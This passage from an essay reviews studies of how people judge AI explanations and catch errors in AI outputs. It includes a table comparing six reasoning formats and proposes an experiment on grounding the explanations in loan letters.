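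The correctness ratings are noisy. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.02 among experts and 0.04 among laypeople, even though Feustel and colleagues calculated it from the three raters in each group who agreed most. A program comparing the signs in each text with the SHAP values would have judged correctness better than either group. Participants also didn't have to make any decisions, so the study can't show whether the misread charts would have led people to wrong ones.

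### Finding a mistake in six formats

Structure might help people check a text as well as help a model write one. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, tested this with 50 students at an American university. GPT-5 solved arithmetic, factual and logic problems in six formats, and the researchers kept 27 problems it solved correctly in all six. They put one error into each of 42 solutions by changing a calculation or a premise. Students saw a mix of correct and altered solutions and had to identify the faulty step, if there was one.

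| Format | False alarms on sound solutions | Faulty step found | Students who found it most helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 2 of 26 (7.7%) | 21 of 22 (95.5%) | 11 |
| Subproblems solved in order | 5 of 24 (20.8%) | 19 of 21 (90.5%) | 11 |
| Majority vote over several attempts | 13 of 104 (12.5%) | 30 of 41 (73.2%) | 0 |
| Direct answer | 3 of 24 (12.5%) | 15 of 25 (60.0%) | 3 |
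| Plan, then solution | 5 of 26 (19.2%) | 12 of 21 (57.1%) | 13 |
| General template, then solution | 4 of 23 (17.4%) | 12 of 23 (52.2%) | 7 |

(The third column counts only cases where the student named a step. Five students saw no difference in helpfulness.)

Lim and colleagues emphasise that the formats people liked produced more false alarms, but the gap between 7.7% and 20.8% is only three answers, which chance could easily produce. The differences in finding the faulty step are much larger. Students nearly always sensed that something was wrong, whatever the format, but with a plan or a template they often blamed the wrong step. This may be because these formats mention the same quantity in several places, or because each format needed its own inserted errors and these weren't equally hard. Factual problems also had errors in only two of the six formats.

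Students slightly preferred the plan format to plain steps, by 13 votes to 11, but were far worse at finding errors in it. Ratings can't reveal such a problem, and they are the only evidence available for many explanation systems, including CLUE and most systems that turn SHAP values into stories.

### Conditions that nobody has tested

Most of these participants were students or online volunteers who spent less than an hour on problems with nothing at stake beyond a small payment. The AI was also wrong far more often than a good system would be, on 40% of items in Cohen and colleagues' later experiments and 50% in He and colleagues'. Someone who sees one error in fifty cases may stop checking, and then a text that makes checking easy would help much less than it did here.

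*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a task closer to real work. Participants reviewed default judgments, which courts issue against people who fail to respond to a lawsuit. The study counted over-reliance only where assisted reviewers followed a wrong recommendation on a point that unassisted reviewers got right, which excluded mistakes that people make without the AI. Reviewers caught most of the AI's errors, and the gains from its correct recommendations outweighed the losses from its wrong ones. But the study only compared reviewers with and without the assistant, so it didn't isolate the effect of the assistant's explanations.

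Tests of grounding itself are rarer still. Feustel and colleagues changed the wording but kept the evidence the same, while He and colleagues added a score to unchanged text. Neither compared an explainer's unrestricted text with a version limited to claims the record supports. To do that with the lender's letters, researchers could have one explainer write letters for 100 applications, some of which the classifier had got wrong. One group of loan officers would read the letters as written, and a second would read them after a program had removed every claim the record didn't support. If invented reasons hide the classifier's errors, the second group should recover from more of them. It might recover from fewer, though, if letters full of exact figures look more authoritative. A third group could read the checked letters with a note saying that a program had checked them, since people may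 be less careful when they know this.
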